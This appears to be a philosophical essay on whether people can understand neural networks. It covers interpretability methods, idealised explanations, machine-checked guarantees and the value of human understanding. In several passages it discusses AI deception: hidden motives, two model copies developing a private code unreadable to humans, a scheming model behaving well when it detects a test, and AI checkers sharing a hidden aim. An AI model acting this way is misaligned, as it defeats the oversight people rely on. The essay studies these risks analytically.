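The texts also have practical uses. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the texts and less than 3% without them.

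But the texts also contain false statements. One text about the couplet mentioned a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across several texts and check them with other methods.

The missing 20 to 40% could have more ordinary causes than concepts with no human translation. The score rose by about the same amount each time the researchers multiplied the amount of training by the same factor, so more training might close some of the gap. The texts may also be too short to include everything, and some of the missing variation may be noise that the model never uses.

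People may not understand the other 60 to 80% either. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not a person can follow the text. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, in which an odd phrase carries information that the second copy uses but no human reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discourage this by starting from ordinary summaries and penalising the first copy for drifting too far from its original way of writing. These measures keep the texts readable, but a readable text can still contain a code. If rewording a text without changing its meaning made the reconstruction much worse, that would suggest the text contained a code.

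The score may also be a poor measure of how much of a model people understand, because a small part of an activation can matter more than a large part. The same doubt applies to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's suggestion that the weak version of Explanatory Optimism could define "most" of a network's behaviour by the share of variation that an explanation accounts for, which this score measures for activations.

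### The words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model's activity that the model is disposed to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is named after the Jacobian, a mathematical table of the rates at which outputs change as inputs change.

For each layer of the model, they calculated how a small change in the activations would alter the model's tendency to produce each word in its vocabulary, immediately or later. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts so that they would reflect the model's general behavior rather than the peculiarities of one conversation. This gives each word a direction in the space of possible activations. For any activation, the lens ranks the words that that activation makes more likely.

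In one case, researchers asked a model to count to five and introspect deeply. The model wrote only the numbers, but the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which were not in the prompt. In another case, the lens indicated that a model had detected a bug in code it was reading.

Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for activity that can be expressed as a combination of just a few of these word directions. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. According to Anthropic, J-space patterns have this influence even though they are smaller in magnitude than other patterns. A text description that accounted for 80% of the variation in an activation could therefore omit something crucial.

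The result is encouraging for Explanatory Optimism, because complex reasoning seems to depend heavily on activity that is closely tied to human words. But the lens returns a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary for any activation, however strange. If the model were reasoning with an alien concept, the lens might show "trick" and "fake" because they were the nearest words, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model was using the ordinary concept of deception. The lens also misses many concepts that take more than one word to express, and its results are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers.

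Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, but they can still represent things people understand. Language models track each word's part of speech, for example, and the number of characters in a line. Most English speakers can't state the rules for ordering adjectives, but linguists can describe them by studying how people speak. Similarly, researchers may be able to describe processes in a model that the model's output tends not to mention.

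Pierucci and colleagues argue that both methods uncover content that human language could already express. They think a model with full access to its own internal state might try to report everything in it and still have no human word that fits. They seem right about this limit on the methods. Neither was designed to find concepts that can't be put into words, so their successes are weak evidence against the existence of such concepts.

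### Telling an alien concept from an unfamiliar one

One person learning a concept is enough to show that humans can learn it, but no number of failed attempts can prove that they can't, because the next explanation might succeed. Failures are stronger evidence the harder people have tried. The existing failures are weak evidence because the methods for turning activations into words are new and still make obvious mistakes, and the grandmasters had only one short lesson.

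A better test would combine the two lines of research. Researchers could follow Pierucci and colleagues' procedure to find a pattern that a model demonstrably uses and that nobody can interpret. They could then teach it as Schut and colleagues taught chess concepts, but with thousands of examples, many more learners, and a comparison group who studied unrelated examples. The learners would then have to recognise new cases and predict what the model would do if someone strengthened the pattern. If they did no better than chance after months of practice, while a small network learned quickly from the same examples, researchers could reasonably suspect that people cannot learn the concept. They still could not be sure, because someone might later find a way to build the concept out of simpler ones.

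Some concepts might be hard to learn even though every part of them is ordinary. Imagine that a model treats a text as having property F if it meets any of ten thousand unrelated, ordinary conditions. Nobody could memorise the conditions, but anyone with the list and enough time could check whether a text had the property. Explanatory Optimism allows memory aids, so by its standard humans can understand this concept. On a stricter view, someone who has to look up every case hasn't grasped the concept, just as the beginner with a list of "thrimes" hasn't grasped what a thrime is.

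The number of alien concepts therefore depends partly on how much help the learner is allowed. The two reasons why account C might be unreadable also partly overlap, since a concept can be unlearnable simply because its definition is too long. If property F is unlearnable for this reason, the best people could hope for is a shorter definition that is right most of the time, because there is no missing idea for them to discover.

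## Whether a readable simplification is enough

If account C is unreadable only because of its length, people could read a shorter version. Suppose account C traces a language model's refusals to 40,000 features and the ways they affect one another. A ten-page version keeps the twelve features with the largest effects and treats each as independently raising or lowering the chance of a refusal. In 98% of cases, it correctly predicts whether the model will refuse. But parts of it are false, because the twelve features do affect one another and the omitted features sometimes matter. Someone who has learned the ten pages can answer many questions about the model's refusals, but it isn't obvious that they understand why it refuses.

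### Useful falsehoods

Scientists often rely on assumptions they know to be false, which philosophers call idealisations. The textbook model of a pendulum, for example, treats the string as weightless, ignores the air, and assumes that the force pulling the weight back to the middle is proportional to the angle of the string. These assumptions imply that a full swing takes 2π√(*L*/*g*) seconds, where *L* is the length of the string in metres and *g* is the strength of gravity, about 9.8 m/s². A one-metre pendulum takes about 2 seconds and a four-metre pendulum about 4, whatever the mass of the weight.

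In fact the force grows more slowly than the angle, so a real pendulum takes longer than the formula predicts. The difference is less than 1% if the pendulum swings out to 20 degrees on each side, but about 18% if it swings out to 90. Physicists know how large the error is, so they know when to stop using the formula.

Nearly everyone agrees that the textbook account helps people understand pendulums, but philosophers disagree about whether its false parts contribute to that understanding. Understanding is factive if it requires what a person accepts about the subject to be true or nearly true. Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik deny that scientific understanding is factive. Elgin says that a model with false assumptions can be "true enough" for a particular purpose, and Potochnik thinks idealisations often give scientists more understanding than literal truths do. Chirimuuta (2020), in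 *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, gives the main reason for such views. A model that copied every feature of the brain would be as hard to understand as the brain, so a model people can use has to omit some features and distort others.

Khalifa and others reply that the understanding comes from the true parts. A physicist who uses the formula believes, correctly, that air makes very little difference to the time of a short swing, not that there is no air. Strevens similarly treats an idealisation as a way of marking what makes no difference to the thing being explained.

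Khalifa's reply works well for the pendulum because physicists can say which truth stands behind each false assumption. A reader of the ten pages might not be able to. If she believes that the twelve features have the largest effects and that their effects on one another rarely change the outcome, her beliefs are true, and Khalifa can say she partly understands the refusals. Another reader, who believes that nothing else in the model matters, would make the same predictions but be wrong about the model. Elgin could say that this second reader also has some understanding, as long as she uses the ten pages only where they are true enough, but she has to know where that is. Physicists learned the pendulum formula's limits from a fuller theory that they can also read, whereas nobody can read the fuller version of the ten pages.

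### Simplified explanations of AI systems

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) uses idealisation to defend a common way of explaining AI decisions. Researchers build a simpler model that approximates the original system and use it to draw conclusions about the original. A method called LIME does this for one decision at a time. If a bank's network turns down an applicant, LIME makes many small changes to the applicant's details and records how the network's output changes. It then fits an equation in which each detail has a fixed weight. The equation might show that the applicant's debts counted heavily against her and her age hardly mattered.

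Critics call LIME's explanations rationalisations because the equation it produces works nothing like the network and sometimes gives a different answer. Fleisher accepts both points but doesn't think they rule out understanding, because idealised models in science also misrepresent what they help people understand. The pendulum formula, for example, replaces a curve with a straight line that fits well near the bottom of the swing, and LIME does much the same near a single input.

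LIME's inventors tried it on a classifier that was supposed to distinguish wolves from huskies and found that the classifier was relying on snow in the background of the pictures. Anyone who learned this understood the classifier's mistakes better, even though LIME's equation was a poor description of how the classifier worked.

This is a good answer to the claim that such methods can never provide understanding, but it doesn't show that any particular equation provides it. Physicists know how the true curve bends away from the straight line, but a bank using LIME usually doesn't know how its network treats applicants who are a little less similar to the one in question. LIME also shows only which inputs the output depends on, so it isn't faithful. The ten-page version is better in both respects, because it describes features inside the model and a program with all of account C could work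 out where the shorter version is wrong.

### Understanding a network through its training

A short account can be true. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording pointed out in 2019 that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, whereas the trained network has millions of weights. The code is far easier to understand than the weights. Lillicrap and Kording conjectured that the same is true of brains, and suggested that neuroscientists concentrate on how brains develop and learn. For AI, their idea means understanding a network through its architecture (how its parts connect), its objective (the measure of error that training reduces) and its training.

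A network's objective and training explain a good deal about its behaviour. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, discusses a network that identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. It is unreliable on darker skin because its developers trained it mainly on pictures of white skin. A person can understand this without looking at the network's weights. The objective and training also explain why the network can recognise melanoma at all.

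But the same code can produce many different networks. Wu and colleagues trained their 100 rearrangement networks in the same way, and many lacked some of the neurons that the others used. A description of this shared training can't explain how one network differs from another. Adding each network's random starting weights would in principle account for the differences but, like the short program that reproduces AlphaZero, it wouldn't show anyone how the network works.

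Many practical questions are about one particular network. An engineer may want to know why a model refused one harmless request and accepted another that was almost identical, or what would happen if she removed a feature. She may also want to know whether the model is scheming. She can't tell this from its training objective if a scheming model would score just as well on it.

The training data is also too large for a person to read. Developers train leading language models on more than a trillion words, and someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 7,600 years to read one trillion. For Khalifa, facts about training belong to the explanatory nexus, so someone who learns them understands the network better. But those facts don't replace an account of what the network does with its inputs.

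### Whether better predictions mean less understanding

Neuroscientists have already had to choose between readable models and accurate ones. Chirimuuta describes devices that record activity from a person's motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, and use it to move a cursor or a robotic arm. A program called a decoder estimates the intended movement from the activity.

An early decoder, published in 1986, assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires most when the person intends to move that way. The decoder draws an arrow for each neuron in its preferred direction, with a longer arrow for faster firing, and adds up the arrows. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires at a rate of 10 and one that prefers "left" fires at 4, the cursor moves about 22 degrees left of straight down. Anyone can see that the cursor would move further left if the second neuron fired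 faster. The decoder's assumptions are false, since real neurons don't follow its rule exactly and their preferred directions aren't evenly spread, but it worked surprisingly well.

More recent decoders use neural networks, which make no explicit assumptions about what the neurons represent. In experiments, one got the cursor to its targets faster than a leading conventional decoder. But the people who built it can't say, even roughly, how the neurons' firing relates to the movement.

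Chirimuuta finds the same pattern in models of vision. In early models, a neuron adds up the light in some parts of an image and subtracts the light in others. These models predicted responses to dots and bars fairly well but failed on natural scenes. Neural networks succeeded on natural scenes. One network, trained on responses to moving patterns like the static on an untuned television, even made fairly good predictions for films of real scenes.

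Chirimuuta concludes that prediction and understanding trade off in this field. The simple models are intelligible because scientists can draw them as circuits, state their assumptions, and see how the output changes with the input. They are inaccurate because the neurons' computations are complicated. Researchers might one day extract the equation hidden in a network, but Chirimuuta thinks it would have too many terms for anyone to see what changing one of them would do. She expects the trade-off where simple equations fit badly and scientists need predictions outside the laboratory, but she doesn't claim that it holds throughout science.

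If she is right, a complete account of a complicated system will always be harder to use than a simplified one, and account C is an extreme case. She also thinks the trade-off counts against factive theories, since the false models provide the understanding. Khalifa could answer that the early decoder helps because it is right that many neurons with different preferences jointly determine the movement.

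In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner deny any fundamental trade-off. They grant that complex models are harder to understand. But neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and Crook and Kästner argue that how easy a model is to understand is a poor guide to how much neuroscientists can learn about the brain from it.

Crook and Kästner imagine a system whose behaviour depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up two of them, and he understands it perfectly. Alice's model adds up all five, each with its own multiplier. She always forgets the fifth factor and sometimes mixes up the multipliers, yet her predictions are usually better than Bob's. For example, if every factor is 10 and the correct multipliers are 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the right answer is 27. Bob predicts 20. If Alice forgets only the fifth factor, she predicts 26. Crook and Kästner say that Alice understands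 the system better than Bob does, although she understands her own model less well.

The example shows that half-understanding an accurate model can be better than fully understanding a crude one. It is less convincing as a reply to Chirimuuta, because its measure of understanding is the accuracy of predictions, and she denies that accurate predictions are enough. Alice also has only five factors to remember. A person who remembered four-fifths of account C would be in a similar position, but nobody could remember that much.

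Crook and Kästner have better evidence in a real network. Researchers studying InceptionV1 found that the part that detects curves has more than 50,000 weights but uses a method that can be described in a few sentences. They rebuilt that part by hand from their description. In this case, an accurate network had a short explanation. How often this will happen is an empirical question, as Crook and Kästner say of their proposal generally, and detecting curves is a much simpler task than deciding which requests to refuse.

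A model that predicts the brain better doesn't always resemble it more, though both sides tend to assume it does. According to Nautilus, Mikhail Genkin and Tatiana Engel tested flexible models in 2020 on artificial data from a system whose workings they knew exactly. Some of the models that predicted best resembled that system least and had features it lacked. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report that as networks approach or exceed human accuracy in vision, their resemblance to the vision of humans and other primates has stopped improving and sometimes gets worse. Scientists who give up a simple model for a more accurate network may therefore lose intelligibility without getting a truer picture of the brain.

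### Understanding the world through a network

Neuroscientists who use a network to model the brain are trying to understand the brain. Sullivan separates this aim from understanding the network itself. She argues that an opaque network can still help people understand the world, provided good evidence connects what the network tracks to what they are studying. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty."

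She compares three networks she considers equally opaque. The melanoma network has low link uncertainty, because doctors already have extensive evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to cancer. They can use the network to understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The link is weaker for another network, Deep Patient, which learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, and its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. That suggests its predictions partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests, rather than the causes of disease.

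The third network guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Shown five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it correctly identified the gay man 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. Sullivan replies that the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones. She argues that since the networks are equally opaque, opacity can't explain why one is more useful for understanding than another.

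Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, thinks this makes understanding too easy. Suppose a scientist trains a network on past weather and it correctly predicts a thunderstorm. To understand why the storm happened, she needs an explanation that she accepts for good reasons and can reason with. The network might contain one, if its weights somehow encode the physics of air, or it might rely on correlations that explain nothing. She can't tell which unless she studies the network closely. Strong evidence that the network's correlations are real would reduce link uncertainty but wouldn't solve this problem.

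Two attempts to learn about orbits illustrate his point. Beisbart discusses one in which researchers trained a network on the movements of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. He calls this a case of "explanation in, explanation out" because the researchers had built two of Newton's laws of motion into the network. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes the other, in which a transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted the planets' movements without finding the laws behind them.

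Beisbart thinks networks can be of some use for understanding the world. Scientists can run a network repeatedly with different inputs to look for causes. In one climate study, a machine-learning model reproduced the observed warming only when its inputs included the effects of human activity. This helped to identify a cause, though it didn't reveal how the cause works. He and Sullivan therefore disagree mostly about what to call the result. Both think scientists can learn something about the world from a network they can't read, and that they need evidence from outside the network.

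For account C, the distinction means that even a perfect explanation of a network may explain very little else. An unreadable account of Deep Patient would contain every step from a patient's records to the prediction of schizophrenia, but might contain nothing about why people develop schizophrenia. A readable summary could mislead a doctor if it were wrong about the network, or if it were right about the network but the doctor mistook it for an explanation of the illness.

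### Readable explanations that are wrong

People often overestimate how well they understand an explanation. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices work. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings fell.

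Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as the capitals of countries or the plots of films, so it wasn't just general overconfidence. It was strongest when a large share of a device's parts were visible. This is worrying for simplified explanations of networks, because a diagram that labels twelve of a network's 40,000 features shows all of its own parts and leaves out the rest. The experiments were about household objects, and interpretability researchers may be more careful, but the feeling of understanding is no more reliable for networks than for zips.

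An explanation can also be easy to follow and predict a network's answers correctly every time, yet be wrong about how the network computes them. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying the 1. Someone who believed this explanation would predict the model's answers to such sums very well, but would be wrong about what would happen if a researcher disabled the features that estimate the size.

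Researchers' own interpretations can mislead them too. A popular method uses a second network to break a model's activity into features, then has a language model write a description of each feature. Researchers score a description by how well it predicts when the feature will be active. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied this method to language models with random weights, and the descriptions scored about as well as they did for trained models. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so clear and accurate descriptions are weak evidence that researchers understand how a trained model does its task.

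### Whether a machine-checked bound would remove the danger

A reader of the ten pages has to trust the rest of account C, but a proof could replace some of that trust. Wu and colleagues did something similar for small networks by describing an idealised version and bounding its difference from the real one. For the language model, a program might use account C to prove that the ten pages correctly predict at least 97% of the model's responses to a specified set of requests. The reader could not follow the proof, but she would know that the ten pages are wrong about at most 3% of those responses.

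Such a bound would be much better evidence than the reader's own confidence, and better than a test on a sample, but it still wouldn't show that the ten pages are faithful to how the model works. The school method of addition gives the right answer to every sum, so it would have an excellent bound for any model that adds well, even one that adds by a different method. To rule this out, the bound would have to cover what happens inside the model. It might guarantee that removing any one of the twelve features changes the model's refusals by about as much as the ten pages predict.

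Even with a guarantee of average accuracy, the remaining 3% could include every case of a dangerous behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 requests. A guarantee for every request would be stronger, but the noise that weakened the proofs about small networks would probably make it worthless for a large one. Researchers could instead try to prove directly that the model never does a particular dangerous thing. If that worked, people would have the safety they wanted because of the proof, not because they understood the ten pages.

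A bound also doesn't prevent the illusion of explanatory depth, because it measures the error in the explanation and not the error in the reader. Researchers could counter the illusion as Rozenblit and Keil did, by having the reader produce the explanation herself. They could also ask her to predict the effects of a change that the ten pages don't mention. If she did well, and if a bound covered changes inside the model as well as its answers, it would be reasonable to say that she understood why the model usually refuses requests. She would not understand the exceptions. She could learn from the bound how common they might be, but not what they were.

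## What is lost when no human understands

Suppose a company has account C for its language model but no readable summary of it. The company still has a guarantee that the property the checker confirmed holds for the inputs the proof covers. A program could also use account C to predict the model's answers, look for inputs that cause trouble, or work out which weights to change. If machines can understand, the program might understand the model. But no person would, and people usually rely on understanding for several things that a guarantee doesn't provide.

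### New conditions and repairs

People who understand a mechanism can often predict what it will do in conditions nobody has tested. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of gravity, which works the same way at the Earth's surface as it does on the orbiting Moon. Theories of neural networks rarely allow such predictions. Researchers can predict how much a network's training error will fall as they add data and computation, but they have no general way to tell in advance which inputs are too unlike the training data for the network to handle.

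Account C could help with this because it describes the model's mechanism. If one of its abilities depends on a certain feature, anyone who can use the account can predict what will happen when that feature is absent, even for inputs the proof doesn't cover. But a machine could do this as well as a person, and probably better.

The same is true of repairs. Nguyen lists several that become possible with knowledge of a network's mechanisms, such as updating the information stored in a model, steering its behaviour and finding the source of its false statements. A machine could use account C to propose new weights, and the checker could confirm that the repaired model still has the old guarantee. The company would not need to know what had been wrong. In *Building a house without foundations?*, an interview study of intensive care in 24 countries, one doctor said that everyone will be happy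 with a black box that works, but not once it stops working or people use it for unintended cases. A machine that could repair the black box would remove much of this worry.

The company would still depend on that machine. Hoda Heidari and Aydin Mohseni begin *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* with an oracle much like de Regt's, and point out that people who relied on it could not carry on if they lost it. They therefore want scientists to keep the skills to work without any particular AI system. They cite an experiment in which people used AI help while learning a new programming library. The help made them worse at debugging and understanding the concepts later, and saved no significant time.

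### Deciding what to verify

A checker can only verify a property that someone has stated in a formal language. Nguyen observes that formal verification generally works only where people can specify precisely what counts as correct. People can easily specify that a network should output the largest number, but specifying that a model should never help one person hurt another is much harder. Anyone who tries has to choose a formal substitute for that requirement and decide whether it is close enough.

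People's aims also affect the choice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that even the right way to measure an explanation's precision depends on what someone wants to do with the result.

A machine could choose the properties, but Heidari and Mohseni argue that people should make such choices even if an AI knew their values perfectly. They compare this to an election, where an AI that could predict the result with certainty still couldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They would let AI propose questions, as long as people set the standards, can state their reasons for accepting a proposal, and have real power to reject it. The comparison works well for large decisions, such as how much risk a society will accept. It is less convincing for the thousands of technical properties that a large verification project might involve, and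 Heidari and Mohseni agree that people can delegate routine choices.

However, people can decide what to require of a thing without understanding how it works. A legislature can require bridges to carry a certain load without knowing any engineering. But someone has to tell the legislators that a bridge can also fail by swaying in the wind, or they won't think to make a rule about it. To choose the right requirements, people need some idea of how the thing could go wrong.

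### A true guarantee that misses the fault

Nguyen mentions a well-known finding that image classifiers are much more likely to recognise a cow on grass than on a beach. In a hypothetical case, a company uses such a classifier to make a driverless car brake for cows. It tests the classifier on 100,000 pictures, of which 49,600 show a cow in a field, 400 show a cow on a bare road, and 50,000 show no cow. The network has learned to answer "cow" only when it detects both a cow-like shape and grass. It misses all 400 cows on roads but is right about every other picture. Its accuracy is 99.6%, and a checker accepts a proof that it is right about at least 99% of the pictures.

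The theorem correctly guarantees that the network is 99% accurate on average, but the car will still hit every cow it meets on a bare road. The company asked about average accuracy when it needed to ask how the network handles cows on roads. Raising the guarantee to 99.6% would not prevent these collisions.

A person who read that the network relies on grass would probably see the problem at once, without being prompted, because they know what the car is for and what roads look like. If the company has only an unreadable account, the account still contains that fact, but no person will come across it.

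A capable machine that knew what the car was for might warn the company that the network misses cows on tarmac, and the company could confirm this with a few photographs. People would then understand the one fact they needed without understanding the rest of the account. But they would be relying on the machine to recognise that the fact mattered and to report it. If it reported nothing, they could not tell whether the network had no such fault or the machine had failed to report one.

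People can understand a network and still be unable to tell that they have asked the wrong question. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to identify criminals from their faces, using more than 1,850 identity photographs. Its accuracy was about 95%. When they retrained it with the labels assigned at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not a fluke. A proof of the network's accuracy on these photographs could have been correct, but Durán objects that criminality is a social category that depends on laws and circumstances, so nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of their face. Anyone who knows something about crime can see this, even if they don't know how the network measures the curve of a mouth.

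### Learning from the network

If people want to learn what a network has discovered, a machine cannot understand it for them. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves learned something about chess that they would not have learned from a proof that AlphaZero plays well.

The same problem has arisen in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of new results from an internal model, many with machine-checkable proofs. Heidari and Mohseni point out that a mathematician could check such a proof line by line and confirm that a result holds without learning why. They propose calling a finding "verified" once someone has checked it by accepted methods, and "understood" only when people can also explain, defend and contest it. They would also require researchers to state in their papers when an argument depends on a finding that nobody understands.

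People can still benefit from a discovery they don't understand. If AI could find a cure years sooner, it would be hard to justify delaying it until scientists understood it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding it, and Heidari and Mohseni would likewise allow a new treatment if trials showed that it worked. But they concede that their view has a cost, because money spent on understanding treatments that already work can't be spent on finding new ones.

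### A check from outside

In most of these cases a machine could do what a person who understood the network would have done, but people would have to trust the machine. The strongest practical argument for human understanding rests on this need for trust. Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI is already better than people at the main tasks of science. Even so, it might become less accurate in unfamiliar areas or not pursue human aims. To rule out either possibility, people need "a check that does not rest wholly on the systems being checked".

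Suppose one AI system finds account C, a second answers questions about it, and a third suggests which properties to verify. If the three had similar training, they might have the same blind spot or, in the worst case, the same hidden aim. The second system might then reassure people about the first whether or not anything was wrong. People can inspect the proof checker, however, and it rejects an invalid proof whatever its source. But it only confirms that the formal conclusion follows. People would still depend on the AI systems to tell them whether that conclusion means what they think and whether it was the right one to prove. Someone who understood the model could judge both questions independently.

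Heidari and Mohseni argue that relying on AI differs from relying on another scientist, because in the second case somebody in the community still understands the matter, and others can question that person and hold them to account. Scientists have also lost many skills to their tools, and few could do by hand what their statistical software does. But in the past, specialists and toolmakers usually understood what other scientists no longer did, and people still judged the results. AI can take over the whole process, including the criticism that would have exposed its mistakes.

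The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof, published in 1977, relied on a computer to check more cases than any person could. According to Heidari and Mohseni, mathematicians came to accept it partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand both the strategy and the program. This proof resembles account B, whereas account C has no strategy that a person could follow.

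The argument gives good reason to want an independent check, but human understanding is not the only kind. The car company could put a real cow on a test track, or pay a rival developer to have its AI look for faults. Heidari and Mohseni accept that the argument would be weaker if people could verify that AI systems had the right aims. The argument also can't justify reading account C, which nobody can read. It does support learning enough about a model to ask questions that no machine has suggested, and being reluctant to use the model where one missed question could be disastrous.

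### Whether reliability is enough

Some philosophers think people can be justified in trusting a process that nobody understands. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend this view, which they call computational reliabilism, for computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to follow. They start from Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If the machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, and the drinker doesn't need to know how it works.

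Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Scientists can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. They can see whether models with different structures agree, as when researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. They can also consider how well the methods have worked before and draw on expert knowledge. Goldman doesn't require anyone to show that a process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek want scientists to justify their trust in each source. They admit they can't say where this chain of justification ends.

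On this view, a machine-checked proof is excellent evidence, and the company is justified in believing its conclusion, though further evidence could defeat that justification. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) says that a reliable process gives people "defeasible reasons" of this kind to act on its results.

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, defends a similar position for medicine. According to *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that researchers still can't explain why lithium helps people with mental illness. He also argues, according to *The Deception of Certainty*, that careful trials are a better guide than causal theories, because some treatments were based on theories that turned out to be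 wrong. This is a strong argument against making understanding a condition of use, since a doctor who insisted on it would have withheld lithium from patients it could help.

Explanations can make people worse at checking a system. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that doctors seem less able to catch a model's major errors when the model emphasises explainability, perhaps because they become overconfident.

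The main difficulty for the reliability view is that a system can be reliable in one place and not in another. Durán acknowledges this with the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its results came close to local doctors' judgement. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) gives two common reasons why models do well in training and then fail in use. Conditions may have changed, or the model may have relied on a misleading correlation, as the cow classifier did.

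People also may not know whether a system is more reliable than they are. If a doctor and a program disagree, computational reliabilism suggests following whichever is more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that in many high-stakes decisions it is unclear which is more reliable.

London's comparison with drugs has another weakness when applied to advanced AI. Lithium doesn't act differently because it is in a trial, but a scheming model might behave well whenever it detected a test. A good test record is therefore weaker evidence about such a model than about a drug. A proof based on the model's weights avoids this problem, since the model can't change what follows from them. In this respect account C is better than any amount of testing, but only for properties that someone thought to prove.

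Computational reliabilism still needs some human understanding, because expert knowledge is one of its sources of evidence. Durán criticizes the makers of the face classifier for ignoring what experts know about crime. Such experts need to understand the subject, but he allows that they may have little idea how a program works. Relying on them is sensible for a program that recommends cancer treatments. It is harder for a language model that people use for almost everything, because no group of experts understands all the subjects it covers.

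### Whether understanding is valuable for its own sake

Even if machines did all the practical work perfectly, people might still lose something by not understanding. Duncan Pritchard argues that they would, because understanding is an achievement and achievements are worth having for their own sake. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, explains the argument by comparing understanding with knowledge. A visitor to Chicago who asks the way to the Sears Tower comes to know where it is, but most of the credit belongs to the person who gave directions. Pritchard thinks nobody can give us understanding this way, because we always have to do significant mental work to get it.

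Understanding can be very easy. Someone who sees a knee knock over an inkwell immediately understands why the ink spilled. Linda Zagzebski gives the example of a stop sign, which takes only a little past experience to understand. Grimm adds that merely knowing a fact can be a great achievement, as when a detective identifies a murderer after months of work.

In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart defends the link between understanding and achievement. He says that some easy cases involve a lesser kind of understanding, which deserves no praise. Others depend on a skill such as reading, which took effort to learn but no longer counts as an achievement for a working scientist. This reasonably describes the understanding scientists care about, but it suggests that the value comes from the effort and skill, and that understanding without them has no special value.

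Nobody would find it easy to understand a large language model, so easy cases are not much of a problem here. A bigger problem is that effort and value don't always go together. Memorising the 34 million operations in account B would be an extraordinary achievement but hardly worth having. Conversely, suppose a machine patiently taught an engineer how part of a model works, much as Socrates leads a slave boy through a geometric proof in Plato's *Meno*. Grimm says the teacher in such a case may deserve most of the credit even for the student's grasp, but it is hard to believe that the engineer's understanding would be worth less to her for that reason.

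Grimm himself suggests that a mind with understanding reflects the world more deeply. A student who accepts Newton's second law on a teacher's word believes something true, but the mind of a student who grasps the law takes on some of the world's structure. If Grimm is right, someone who merely accepted every line of account C would miss this good as well as the practical ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Wayne Riggs among the philosophers who think people understand how things fit together, rather than isolated facts. On this view, a checker's verdict alone doesn't give people understanding, because it is an isolated fact, however much work went into establishing it.

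Grimm is cautious about how much this is worth. He is surer that we value understanding for practical reasons than for purely intellectual ones. He also doubts that every piece of understanding is better than every piece of knowledge, since understanding why a feather fell one way rather than another may be trivial. Much of what goes on in a language model may be just as trivial. It would be a small loss if nobody ever understood why a model produces one synonym rather than another, but a large one if nobody understood a network's explanation of how a disease develops.

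Grimm's suggestion doesn't require the mind to be human, so a machine's understanding might be valuable too. But if understanding is good for whoever has it, as friendship is, a machine's understanding wouldn't make up for the loss of ours.

### Epistemic disempowerment

Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that these losses could spread to whole fields of knowledge. As machines do more of the world's intellectual work, they may make discoveries before people do. By default, humans would end up "living in a world built by knowledge that no human understands". Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this epistemic disempowerment. Science is already so specialised that nobody understands all of it, but they imagine a future in which no human understands the latest advances in any discipline.

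Most people can't explain how their phones or vaccines work, but some people can. Heidari and Mohseni argue that a society can't contest or correct what nobody in it understands, so it doesn't really govern itself, however much power its machines give it. This is most worrying for systems that make important decisions about people's lives, and matters much less if nobody understands why a new alloy is slightly stronger.

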